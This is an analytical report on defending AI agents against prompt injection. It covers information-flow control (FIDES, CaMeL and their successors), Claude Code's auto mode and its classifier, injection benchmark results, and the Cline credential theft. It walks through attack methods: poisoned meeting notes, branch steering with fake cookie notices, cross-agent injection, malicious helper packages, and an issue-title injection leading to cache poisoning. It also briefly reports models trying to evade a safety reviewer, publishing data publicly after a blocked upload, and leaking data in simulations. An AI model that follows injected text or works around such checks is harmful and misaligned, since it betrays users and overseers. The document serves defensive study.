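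*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), which introduced FIDES, rejects noninterference as too strict for agents because it would in effect bar an agent from taking any publicly visible action after reading something private. It uses a weaker condition, explicit secrecy, which considers each possible sequence of actions separately. Suppose a program opens /m if the user's name starts with M and /n if it starts with N. An outsider can tell the two cases apart, so the program violates noninterference. But the action "open /m" has the same effect whatever the name is, so the program satisfies explicit secrecy. Explicit secrecy therefore forbids an agent from copying private data into a request, but still allows it to reveal private data through its choice of request.

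### How CaMeL handles a request

In 2023 Willison proposed building an agent from two language models. A privileged model can use tools but never sees untrusted text, which a quarantined model without tools reads instead. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes a flaw in this design. An attacker could still trick the quarantined model into returning false data, such as the wrong email address, and the privileged model would use it without seeing it. The paper's design, CaMeL, keeps the two models and adds a program that tracks every value.

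Suppose Maya asks her assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and tells it that the document's name and Bob's address are in the meeting notes. An attacker has hidden an instruction in the notes to give a different address. Based on the account in Willison (2025), *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, CaMeL would deal with the request like this:

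1. The planning model reads Maya's request and nothing else. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: find the notes, extract the document's name, extract Bob's address, fetch the document and email it to that address. The model has not seen the notes, so the attacker cannot add a step.
2. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, fetches the notes. It attaches tags that record where they came from and who may read them.
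3. The quarantined model extracts the name and the address. The hidden instruction deceives it, and it returns the attacker's address. It cannot do more than that, because it has no tools and its answer must have the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter stores the address with the same untrusted source as the notes. The planning model never sees it.
5. The interpreter fetches the document and records that Maya and Bob may read it.
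6. Before sending the email, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that allows or denies the action. If Maya's policy requires a trusted address or a recipient who may already read the document, the attacker's address fails. CaMeL refuses to send the email or asks Maya.

This process didn't depend on detecting that the hidden instruction was an attack, and the policy can be written without knowing the attacker's address.

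The same policy can interrupt Maya even when nobody is attacking her. If she hasn't shared the document with Bob and his address isn't in her contacts, his real address fails the check for the same reasons as the attacker's. CaMeL then has to ask her, and she has to verify that the address is really Bob's.

The design could also keep Maya's notes hidden from the company that supplies the planning model. Reading text is easier than planning, so the quarantined model could be small enough to run on her own computer.

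### Completed tasks and stopped attacks

AgentDojo is a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks set in a simulated office, travel service, bank and Slack workspace. Pairing these tasks with injected instructions gives 629 attack cases. In Microsoft's tests for the FIDES paper, an undefended agent based on GPT-4o completed an average of 84 percent of the ordinary tasks, and 152 attacks succeeded against it.

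*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that CaMeL completed 67 percent of tasks in its original evaluation. Other researchers later measured lower scores. *SecureClaw* (2026) and *Kairos* (2026) compared CaMeL with newer defences, and *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) tested it with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model.

| Run of CaMeL | Successful attacks | Tasks completed with no attack |
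|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw* | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 (30%) |
| *Kairos*, first model | 0.2% | 38% |
| *Kairos*, second model | 0.4% | 40% |
| Nikolaou and colleagues | Not tested | 49 of 97 (51%) |

These runs used different models and somewhat different set-ups, so they don't give CaMeL a single score. In all of them, CaMeL stopped nearly every attack in the benchmark but left many legitimate tasks undone.

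In the run by Nikolaou and colleagues, CaMeL did not complete 48 tasks, for two main reasons. In 22 of these tasks, the policies allowed the plan, but the plan did not do what the user wanted. A better planning model might complete many of those 22. In at least 17 others, the policies blocked a legitimate request. Tallam and Miller blame many of CaMeL's failures on policies that treat all untrusted data as equally risky. They suggest applying the full checks only to actions that are irreversible or visible outside the organisation.

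*SecureClaw* introduces a defence that completed 59 of the 97 ordinary tasks, twice as many as CaMeL, but let through four of the 629 attacks. Four successes may be too many if attackers can try as often as they like, but the extra 30 tasks are worth a little more risk when the agent can leak only trivial information, such as a lunch menu.

A score of zero on AgentDojo is also weaker evidence than it used to be. *aiAuthZ* (2026) reports that the benchmark's standard attack failed in all 20 banking cases on each of two current models with no defence. The main argument for CaMeL is therefore its design, which prevents an injected instruction from adding a step, however persuasive the instruction is.

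CaMeL also uses more computation than an undefended agent. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens on the median AgentDojo task, the largest increase of any defence in the comparison.

### Tasks that need instructions from the data

Even a better planning model couldn't write the full plan for some tasks in advance. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if the same sequence of actions completes it whatever data the agent finds. For "Send today's schedule to my boss", the agent reads the calendar and sends an email whatever the calendar contains. A data-dependent task, such as "complete the tasks due today in my to-do app", requires different actions depending on what is on the list.

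CaMeL's planner can write a program that handles expected cases, such as creating a calendar entry if an email contains a meeting request. But if Maya's to-do list includes cancelling a gym membership and the program has no step for that, CaMeL cannot add one after reading the list.

Costa and colleagues count 5 percent of AgentDojo's office tasks and 10 percent of its travel tasks as data-dependent, compared with about 43 percent in banking and Slack. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. A prompt injection also works by getting the agent to follow instructions in text it reads, so a defence that never lets outside text choose an action has to block the user's request as well as the attack.

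### FIDES decides one step at a time

Microsoft's FIDES is less strict than CaMeL so that it can handle more of these tasks. Its planner chooses one action, sees part of the result and then chooses the next. FIDES keeps a label for everything the planner has read. If a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than that, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool or have a quarantined model answer a question about its contents.

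The planner can also look inside a variable, but then everything it does afterwards takes on that variable's label. To avoid this, a developer can restrict an answer to yes or no. If the planner learns only whether one of Maya's emails asks for a meeting, the email's author can influence it by at most one bit. A policy can allow that much influence and let the planner create the calendar entry. The one-bit limit applies to each answer, so a careful policy would also limit how many answers the planner may use.

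The next table gives the percentage of AgentDojo tasks completed with GPT-4o when there was no attack. An ordinary planner sees all the data it fetches.

| Setting | Ordinary planner, no policies | Ordinary planner, with policies | FIDES, with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |
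| Average | 84.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 |

Most of the loss came from the policies, and hiding data in variables recovered some of it. The travel tasks were an exception because their policies let many tools run in untrusted contexts, so the ordinary planner lost nothing and FIDES only made the work more complicated. FIDES did better with a stronger model, completing 68 percent of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o1.

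No attacks succeeded against FIDES with its policies on, compared with 21 with the policies off. The researchers made this result easier to achieve by labelling every field used in an AgentDojo attack as untrusted. Outside a benchmark, developers don't know in advance which fields attackers will choose. The count also excludes attacks that changed the wording of a message without changing the agent's actions.

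FIDES would probably have stopped Paul's attack on Claude, although explicit secrecy doesn't require it to. Once the planner has read Maya's name, every address it writes is labeled private, so a policy can block the request for /m. But if the planner saw the memory summary that Claude receives in every conversation, the same policy would block every page the planner chose to open. Claude could browse only if the program kept the memory in a variable until a task needed it.

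### Six ways to build a narrower agent

CaMeL and FIDES try to protect an agent that can do many kinds of work. In June 2025, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, argued that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models. They advise developers to build agents for particular jobs instead. Once such an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful effects. The paper describes six designs:

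| Design | How it works | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading anything | Change what a planned email contains |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns something simple, such as yes or no | Have a false invoice counted as real |
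| Dual LLM | A quarantined model reads, and a privileged model acts | Supply a false value, such as an address |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Change what a planned email contains |
| Context minimisation | The program deletes the user's message before the model writes its answer | Influence the search that the message started |

A customer-service assistant that only sends people to the right settings page can use the first design with almost no loss of function, but Maya's email assistant can't, because it has to read her mail to summarise it.

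Unlike the basic code-then-execute design, CaMeL has tags and policies that can stop a planned email from going to the wrong person. An attacker's calendar entry can still put a false appointment into the schedule that Maya sends to her boss.

### Agents that look at a screen

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, January 2026) applies CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen and clicking. Such an agent normally checks the screen before each action, but CaMeL's planner cannot see it. The planner therefore writes a program with a branch for each situation it might meet. A quarantined model looks at the screen and reports, for example, whether there is a cookie notice, and the program follows the matching branch.

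These plans averaged 213 lines and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and five tool calls for AgentDojo's. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, the design retained up to 57 percent of a leading model's performance when a task counted as completed if any of five plans worked. With only one plan, it retained 28 percent. The model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a current one would probably do better.

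CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent in these tests. A version based on FIDES used 29.6 times as many because it sent the planner the whole history again at every step.

An attacker could still choose which branch the program followed, which Foerster and colleagues call Branch Steering. They put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan already included closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and landed on the attacker's site. If the next step had been to type in Maya's details, the attacker could have received them. Two added checks, one comparing the screenshot with the page's code and one asking a second model, did not reliably stop these attacks.

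Policies are also harder to write for such agents. A policy for sending email can check the recipient, but a click at certain coordinates could delete a file or open a menu, depending on what is on the screen.

### Agents that call other agents

CaMeL's protection can also fail when one protected agent gives work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each with its own copy of CaMeL. A coordinator got job applicants' details from a database agent and asked a messaging agent to send a summary to a colleague. The researchers had hidden in the database an instruction to email the details to an outside address as well.

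The database agent and the coordinator followed their original plans. But the coordinator included the summary in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The messaging agent's planning model read the hidden instruction and added the extra email. Each copy of CaMeL worked as designed, but the text lost its untrusted label when it passed from one agent to the next.

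The researchers' repair sends instructions and data between agents separately and keeps the data's tags. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with separate copies of CaMeL and never with the repair. The repair reduced usefulness, though only modestly with the strongest models. The tests used no data policies, so they measured whether an attacker could change the agents' actions but not how well a policy on recipients would have worked.

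### Labels that only become stricter

Label creep is the tendency of restrictive labels to spread through a system until they block harmless work, such as the dictated replies in *Trojan Hippo*.

Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this with thousands of abstract tasks and no language models. Labels spread less when agents could communicate directly instead of through a coordinator, when more agents shared the work, and when only a few of them handled sensitive data. But direct communication also creates more connections to monitor. Five agents that can all talk to each other have 10, and 20 agents have 190. Even the ideal arrangement could not fully prevent label creep. Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need declassification, a controlled way to relax a label.

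*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent read untrusted text in a temporary copy of itself. The copy can return only an answer of a fixed form, and the program then discards the copy, so the original agent's label doesn't change. In tests, the agent completed 64 to 91 percent of its tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs.

Other successors run their checks before the agent acts. CaMeLoT analyses CaMeL's plan for forbidden sequences, such as isolating a computer from the network without approval, so it can reject the plan before any tool runs. It cannot check facts that are known only once the plan is running, such as who has access to a file at that point. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes its actions in the programming language Scala, and the compiler rejects any program that could leak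 classified data. This design treats the cloud-based model as a possible attacker, whereas CaMeL trusts its planner.

### Microsoft's experimental releases

In May 2026 Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental part of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. A stranger's report contains a hidden request to read a file of passwords and post its contents as a public comment. The agent may be deceived and even read the file, but the file is labeled private, so FIDES blocks the comment or asks a person to approve it.

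Microsoft and GitHub also added experimental labels to GitHub's connector and to Copilot CLI, a programming agent. According to Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, the labels prevent the kind of leak that Willison wrote about in May 2025, in which a public message on GitHub led an agent to reveal private projects. An agent that has read both untrusted and private material cannot post publicly. An agent that works only with public projects, or only with private ones, can finish without interruption.

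The same labels can prevent mistakes when there is no attacker. In Microsoft's example, Alex asks an agent to answer his email. Priya has sent him early sales figures, and Marco has asked about them. Once the agent has read both messages, it may automatically send its reply only to Alex, because only he was entitled to read both. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the agent could have answered him automatically.

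Both releases leave gaps. If a developer forgets to label a tool, Agent Framework treats it as trusted and public. In Copilot CLI, the policies cover only some of the tools in GitHub's connector and no other connectors.

### What the guarantee leaves out

*SPA* (2026), which extends information-flow control to agents that keep data between requests, points out that detailed policies are only as reliable as the people who write one for each tool. GitHub's rule of labeling material from private projects as trusted is reasonable, but it can fail if an employee pastes a customer's email into a private project, because any instructions in the email would also be labeled trusted.

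Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that users may tire of approving actions. Willison gives the example of Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. Maya may be just as tired when CaMeL prompts her to confirm that an address from her meeting notes is Bob's.

An attacker can also mislead the user without changing the agent's actions. Hidden text in one of Maya's emails could make the quarantined model return an empty summary, and the program would display it as planned. In David C's recruitment example, text in a CV could still make the model give it a high score. A policy that accepts only trusted values would prevent this, but then the agent could not score CVs.

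Tallam and Miller describe three side channels that remain in CaMeL: how many times a program repeats an action, whether it stops with an error, and how long it takes. Suppose Maya asks her assistant to look up each of her medicines on a public website. The website's owner can count the requests to learn how many she takes, even if every request is identical. An error that occurs only when a secret meets some condition reveals one bit per run. These channels are harder to use than the one Paul found, because the attacker cannot write the plan and has to wait for one that happens to reveal something useful. Tallam and Miller suggest limiting repetitions that depend on private data and combining similar requests into one. The explicit secrecy that FIDES aims for does not cover timing or the order of actions either.

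CaMeL also assumes that the user's request is genuine. In Reprompt, CoSnitch and SearchLeak, the attacker wrote the request and put it in a link for the victim to click. CaMeL's planner would have treated that text as the user's own and produced a plan to steal the data. A policy on who may receive the data might still have stopped the theft.

Finally, the program protects only the routes it is set up to check. Costa and colleagues normally check policies before tool calls and treat answers to the user as harmless, although they say a developer can check answers too. Maya's appointment date leaked through an answer when her browser loaded an image. Microsoft suggests treating links to unapproved sites as public channels, which would have caught that leak but not SearchLeak, where the image's address was on Bing, an approved site.

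## Keeping all three capabilities and resisting the injection: Claude Code's auto mode

CaMeL's guarantee holds however persuasive an injected instruction is, but in later tests CaMeL completed only 30 to 51 percent of ordinary tasks. Anthropic instead lets its programming agent, Claude Code, read a developer's files, open web pages and send data out. Since August 2026, new sessions on most plans have let it do this without asking the user to approve each step. Anthropic relies on the model to ignore injected instructions, and on an automatic check to block harmful actions if the model doesn't.

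### The case for keeping the capabilities

Even when an agent has all three capabilities, an injection can leak data only if the model follows the injected text. If the model almost never does, open routes hardly matter, including ones nobody has discovered. The same resistance would also prevent harms that don't involve a leak, such as a deleted database or a redirected payment.

It would also inconvenience the user very little, because a programming agent could keep the open network access it needs. People tend to switch off restrictions that annoy them, so a looser control they keep on protects them more than a strict one they turn off.

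All of this depends on "almost never" being true of the attacks that people will actually try, including those they have not yet written.

### How auto mode decides

Claude Code used to ask before every file change and every shell command, a typed instruction to the computer's operating system. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the alternative in March as a preview, and Anthropic opened it to all users in July. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), it works like this:

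1. When Claude fetches a web page, a file or a tool's output, a probe checks the content for attempts to take over the model. If it finds one, the program adds a warning to the context before Claude sees the result.
2. When Claude proposes an action, the program first applies the user's own permission rules. It ignores any rule broad enough to let arbitrary code through.
3. A classifier then compares the action with what the user asked for. It aims to block anything irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment.
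4. After a block, Claude looks for a safer way or asks the user. Three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, return Claude Code to manual approval.

The warning in the first step helps only if Claude acts on it. Opus 4.7, an earlier model, saved false memories in half of Rehberger's trials even though it showed suspicion in all of them.

The classifier also checks where code is going, since sending code to a public project may be a leak even when sending it to the team's private project may be routine. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve exfiltration, so a user who wants such a transfer has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. This is a sensible response to Anthropic's February exercise, in which an employee unknowingly asked Claude to send out their credentials and Claude did so. But the rule only works when the classifier recognises an action as exfiltration.

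The fourth step relies on the model accepting a refusal. OpenAI's programming agent Codex has a similar check called Auto-review, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tests how models respond when Auto-review blocks them. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5 percent of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command, while the newer GPT-6 Astra never tried to get around it.

Auto mode can also stop leaks that involve no attacker. At Anthropic, after a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, and the classifier blocked the attempt.

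### Why Anthropic changed the default

From 14 August 2026, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user had already chosen another setting. Auto mode stayed optional at first for Enterprise customers and for developers using the API.

Anthropic justified the change mainly by showing how badly manual approval worked. Users approved 97 percent of permission requests. About 62 percent of users had ever bypassed the checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed. When Claude presented a whole plan, however, users rejected it 39 percent of the time. Some of those rejections were presumably about taste rather than safety, but users do seem to read requests that give them something to judge.

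To measure the problem directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous commands never ran. Anthropic then checked whether auto mode would have blocked the same commands.

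| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 (89%) |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 (11%) |
| Total | 143 (13.6%) | 910 (86.4%) | 1,053 |

Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's refusal rate did not change with session length.

The table also shows that the testers refused only six of the 116 commands auto mode let through, so using both would have raised the share caught only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. A person who had to judge only a few unusual actions might do better, since attention falls as the number of requests rises.

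The testers may have been careless because they were working in a test environment and had no projects of their own to lose. They may also have been more careful because they knew someone was evaluating them. Neither effect seems likely to explain a gap of 75 percentage points. A more important limit is that the commands were plainly dangerous and no attacker had disguised them. The study is good evidence that auto mode reviews actions better than a tired person does, but it provides little evidence about prompt injection.

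Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Because users chose their own mode, the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier against deliberate attacks by inserting harmful actions into records of real coding work. Anthropic strengthened the classifier using some of these attacks, and Apollo tested it again with others Anthropic had not seen. The strengthened classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2 percent of those it had previously caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. The improvement on unseen attacks suggests that Anthropic did more than block Apollo's specific examples.

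### None of 720 attempts

To test resistance to prompt injection, Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to prepare 72 scenarios in which outside content was designed to make the agent do something irreversible, such as leak sensitive data, commit fraud or help steal passwords. Anthropic did not see the scenarios in advance. Trajectory Labs tuned the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, then ran each one ten times against newer models, using the versions of Claude Code and Codex available on 17 July. Both agents used the same browser connection, without the extra safeguards in Anthropic's and OpenAI's browser extensions.

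Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, all in auto mode, withstood every one of "the 720 attack attempts". This is probably the number for each model rather than the total for all three, because ten runs of 72 scenarios make 720, and the attack success rates of 5.83 and 19.03 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol match 42 and 137 out of 720. The three Claude models would then have faced 2,160 attempts in total. The counts below assume this reading.

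| Agent and setting | Successful attacks | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Three Claude models, auto mode | 0 of 2,160 | 0% |
| Claude models, checks bypassed | About 2 of 2,160 | 0.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Auto-review | 42 of 720 | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, full access | 137 of 720 | 19.03% |

The last row shows that the attacks could work, even on a model they were not designed for. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published, and has since replaced GPT-5.6 Sol with a more resistant model, so the comparison between the companies is out of date.

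The second row matters more for judging auto mode. With every check bypassed, the Claude models resisted all but about two of the attacks, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. Even if auto mode had no effect and the two successes were split at random between the settings, there would be a one-in-four chance that both occurred with the checks bypassed. The experiment is therefore evidence about the models' training and hardly tests the classifier that Anthropic was making the default.

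### What zero successes can show

An attack that never worked in a test may still work sometimes. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

For 720 attempts, the bound is about 0.4 percent, because a higher success rate would have produced at least one success more than 95 percent of the time.

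But the 720 attempts were 72 scenarios run ten times each. A model that detects a malicious page on the first run will probably detect it on the next nine, so the repeats mostly measure the model's consistency. If only the 72 scenarios count as independent, the bound rises to about 4 percent. The appropriate bound is somewhere between the two figures, and scenarios that share a technique would weaken the evidence further.

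Older figures show that repeated attempts can be far from independent. VentureBeat reports that, in a system card Anthropic published in February 2026, single attempts against one kind of agent without safeguards succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, while attackers who had 200 attempts succeeded 78.6 percent of the time. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have reached 78.6 percent by the eighth attempt. Evidently, some targets gave in quickly while others resisted almost indefinitely.

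The choice of bound makes a large difference to someone facing many attacks. An attacker with 100 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 34 percent of the time at a rate of 0.4 percent per attempt, and about 98 percent of the time at 4 percent. Both bounds are the worst rates compatible with the test, and the low rate without any checks suggests the true figure for attacks of this kind is well below 4 percent.

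### When the attacker adapts

Neither bound covers an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. The calculation treats the next attack as a random draw from the same collection, but a real attacker keeps changing an attack until it works.

Trajectory Labs' attacks were adapted to Opus 4.7 and stayed fixed when tested against the newer models and auto mode. An attacker with an ordinary Claude subscription can practise privately against the current version of Claude and send the victim only an attack that works. The victim's logs would then contain none of the failed attempts that David C hopes defenders will notice.

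In October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second* reported that adaptive attacks broke twelve published defences, most of them more than 90 percent of the time.

An attacker will look for a request that seems ordinary to both the model and the classifier, so the two layers can't be assumed to fail independently. If they did, a model that obeys 0.09 percent of injections and a classifier that misses 11 percent of dangerous commands would together let through only about one attack in 10,000.

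The day after Anthropic published its results, Willison suggested an attack that auto mode might not stop. Suppose a project's instructions tell the agent to run a small helper program before running the tests. Developers often do this, and the command looks harmless. But the helper is a malicious package that sends out every file it can reach. Auto mode reviews the agent's actions, but the theft happens inside a program the agent already has permission to run. Willison wrote that he was "not sure how any version of auto mode could protect" against this.

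He accepted that auto mode is better than asking people to approve everything, and said he would love to believe that Anthropic had solved the problem. He had predicted a disaster involving a programming agent in 2026 and hoped to be wrong. But he wanted more independent confirmation, and noted that auto mode would still have allowed 11 percent of the dangerous commands in the tester study.

Later that month, Rehberger published an attack on Claude Code with Opus 5 in auto mode that by his count worked 80 percent of the time (Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*). The attack got the agent to run harmful code from a download without recognising that it was harmful. In a few runs Claude noticed what had happened and tried to stop the harmful program, but auto mode blocked the command. Willison's account includes no public sign of a fix.

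Willison later agreed with a reader that this was not a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed malicious instructions from the website. The case therefore doesn't contradict Anthropic's claim about the 720 attempts, which concerned injected instructions, but that distinction doesn't help a user who has lost files. A model could resist every hidden command and still leak data by running a program it had misjudged, so injection resistance alone cannot make the three-capability combination safe for an agent that runs other people's code.

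Rehberger recommends running unattended agents in a container or virtual machine, restricting their network access, monitoring them, and keeping home folders and passwords out of their reach. Most of these measures limit what the agents can do. For credentials an agent needs, Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* suggests using accounts with a strict spending limit and no access to live systems, so that a thief gains little.

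### Results in recent system cards

A system card is the report a laboratory publishes on a model's abilities and safety. Anthropic's and OpenAI's system cards both include results on a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that runs contests in attacking AI agents. OpenAI's version used 1,810 selected attacks from contests in early 2026, covering programming, tool use and control of a computer. The score is the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a given harmful goal succeeds.

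| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |

The Claude figures come from The Decoder, which also reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If the scenarios are independent, the same calculation as before gives an upper bound of about 2.3 percent on the attack success rate. Small differences between the two companies' scores mean little because the companies may not have used exactly the same attacks or settings, but the improvement within each company is clearer.

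Opus 5 resisted every attack in the Trajectory Labs collection, but attacks in the other collection succeeded 2.0 percent of the time. An organisation that relied only on the Trajectory Labs test would have thought the model safer than it is.

In September, Anthropic described its next release, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, as its most robust yet on an external injection benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2 followed in November, so the scores for Fable 5 and Opus 5 apply to the summer's models.

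OpenAI's own test produced better results than Gray Swan's. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79 percent of indirect injections, compared with 96.23 percent for its predecessor, so it failed about one-eighteenth as often. At that rate, an attacker making fifteen independent attempts would succeed at least once about 3 percent of the time, well under the 8.5 percent that Gray Swan estimated. One likely reason is that OpenAI trains its models on the same kind of attack. It built GPT-Red, a model that attacks other models, and used its injections to train GPT-5.6, which then became highly resistant to them. OpenAI extended the method for Astra and also based its internal test on GPT-Red. Astra's high score therefore partly reflects training against a familiar attacker, so Gray Swan's outside result deserves more weight.

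Google's figures are harder to use. According to VentureBeat, Google said in its Gemini 3 material that the model resisted injection better than earlier ones but gave no absolute attack rates. The rate could have fallen from 40 percent to 20, for example, or from 2 percent to 1.

A model can also leak data without an injection. OpenAI put Astra in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, and it sent data where it shouldn't have in 4.3 percent of cases. Telling Astra when to ask for confirmation didn't help (the rate was 4.5 percent), though the same instructions had cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate from 14.1 to 8.8 percent. OpenAI made these tasks difficult on purpose, so the rates in everyday use should be much lower. A limit on where data can go would help with these mistakes, but resistance to injection would not.

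### What the laboratories now claim

Anthropic's staff have made stronger claims than those in its published article. Cat Wu told Willison in a public interview that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack", and Thariq Shihipar wrote that the company should have called the article "defeating the lethal trifecta". Boris Cherny called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" (Willison 2026, post of 25 July). In the article, Anthropic says only that auto mode reduces risk for most users. Auto mode "does not eliminate risk" because it relies on classifiers, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

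OpenAI's position has changed less. It calls Astra its most robust model, nine months after saying publicly that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved (Fortune). In March 2026, OpenAI wrote that it expected a "maximally intelligent" model to resist manipulation better than a human worker could, but that using one would not always be practical or affordable. It compared an agent to a customer-service worker who is allowed to give refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie and some lies to succeed, so a separate system limits how much the worker can pay out.

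In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. The company says it used the findings to strengthen auto mode in all its products, but the published data covers only Claude Code. In an email or office assistant, the classifier will have to determine whether the user wanted to send a message to a stranger, often without the clear distinction between public and private projects that helps it with code.

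## Attacks outside researchers' demonstrations

Most known leaks from AI agents are researchers' demonstrations, and vendors have often reported no sign that anyone else had used the flaw, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak. If criminals rarely look for the next route, quickly closing one route may be enough in practice, even though others stay open. In 2026, however, an unknown attacker stole a credential for publishing a popular programming tool, and in a separate incident a cloud provider tried to collect data from its own customers' agents.

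### The theft of Cline's publishing credentials

Cline is an open-source programming agent. On 21 December 2025 its makers set up a second agent, based on Claude, to sort the issues (bug reports and requests) that people post on Cline's GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and Claude could run shell commands and open web pages while handling it.

In *Clinejection*, on the blog adnanthekhan, the security researcher Adnan Khan explains how an attacker could get from an issue's title to Cline's credentials:

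1. The program copied the title into Claude's prompt. A title that imitated an error message could tell Claude to install a certain package.
2. The package ran the attacker's code during installation, so Claude had no chance to inspect it first.
3. The code filled the project's cache, where GitHub keeps files for later jobs, with more than 10 GB of junk. GitHub then deleted the older files, and the code put altered ones in their place.
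4. Cline's nightly release job loaded the altered files and ran the attacker's code. This job had the credentials for publishing Cline on the package site npm and in two stores for editor extensions.

Claude Opus 4.5 installed the package in every test Khan ran on a copy of the project.

Claude could not read the publishing credentials directly. Its GitHub permissions were narrow, and the only important secret it could reach directly was a key for Anthropic's API. A developer checking for Willison's three capabilities would have found untrusted text and outside communication, but very little private data. The cache that Claude's job shared with the release job provided an indirect route to the credentials, much as a shared memory connected the two sessions of Maya's assistant.

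| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 January | Khan reports the flaw to Cline and gets no reply |
| 31 January to 3 February | Cline's nightly release job fails in ways that suggest someone has altered the cache |
| 9 February | Khan publishes the flaw, and Cline removes the sorting agent within 30 minutes |
| 10 February | An anonymous person tells Khan that they have working Cline credentials, and Khan warns Cline |
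| 11 February | Cline tells Khan that it has revoked all the old credentials |
| 17 February | Someone uses an old npm credential to publish an altered version of Cline |

Cline had deleted the wrong npm credential. According to its *Post-mortem*, staff had checked a management page that showed no active credentials, but it did not list the exposed one.

The altered version, which was available for about eight hours, also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent, without users' permission. grith.ai's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) puts downloads at about 4,000. Cline reports that nobody took user data or delivered malicious code. The attacker could have used the same credential to publish malware, so only the attacker's restraint spared users serious harm.

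Nobody has publicly identified the attacker, and the evidence for the first step is partly circumstantial. Khan called the sorting agent the most obvious way in but was not certain the attacker had used it. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* identifies a particular issue whose title copied Khan's public test. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says the injection "reportedly" happened.

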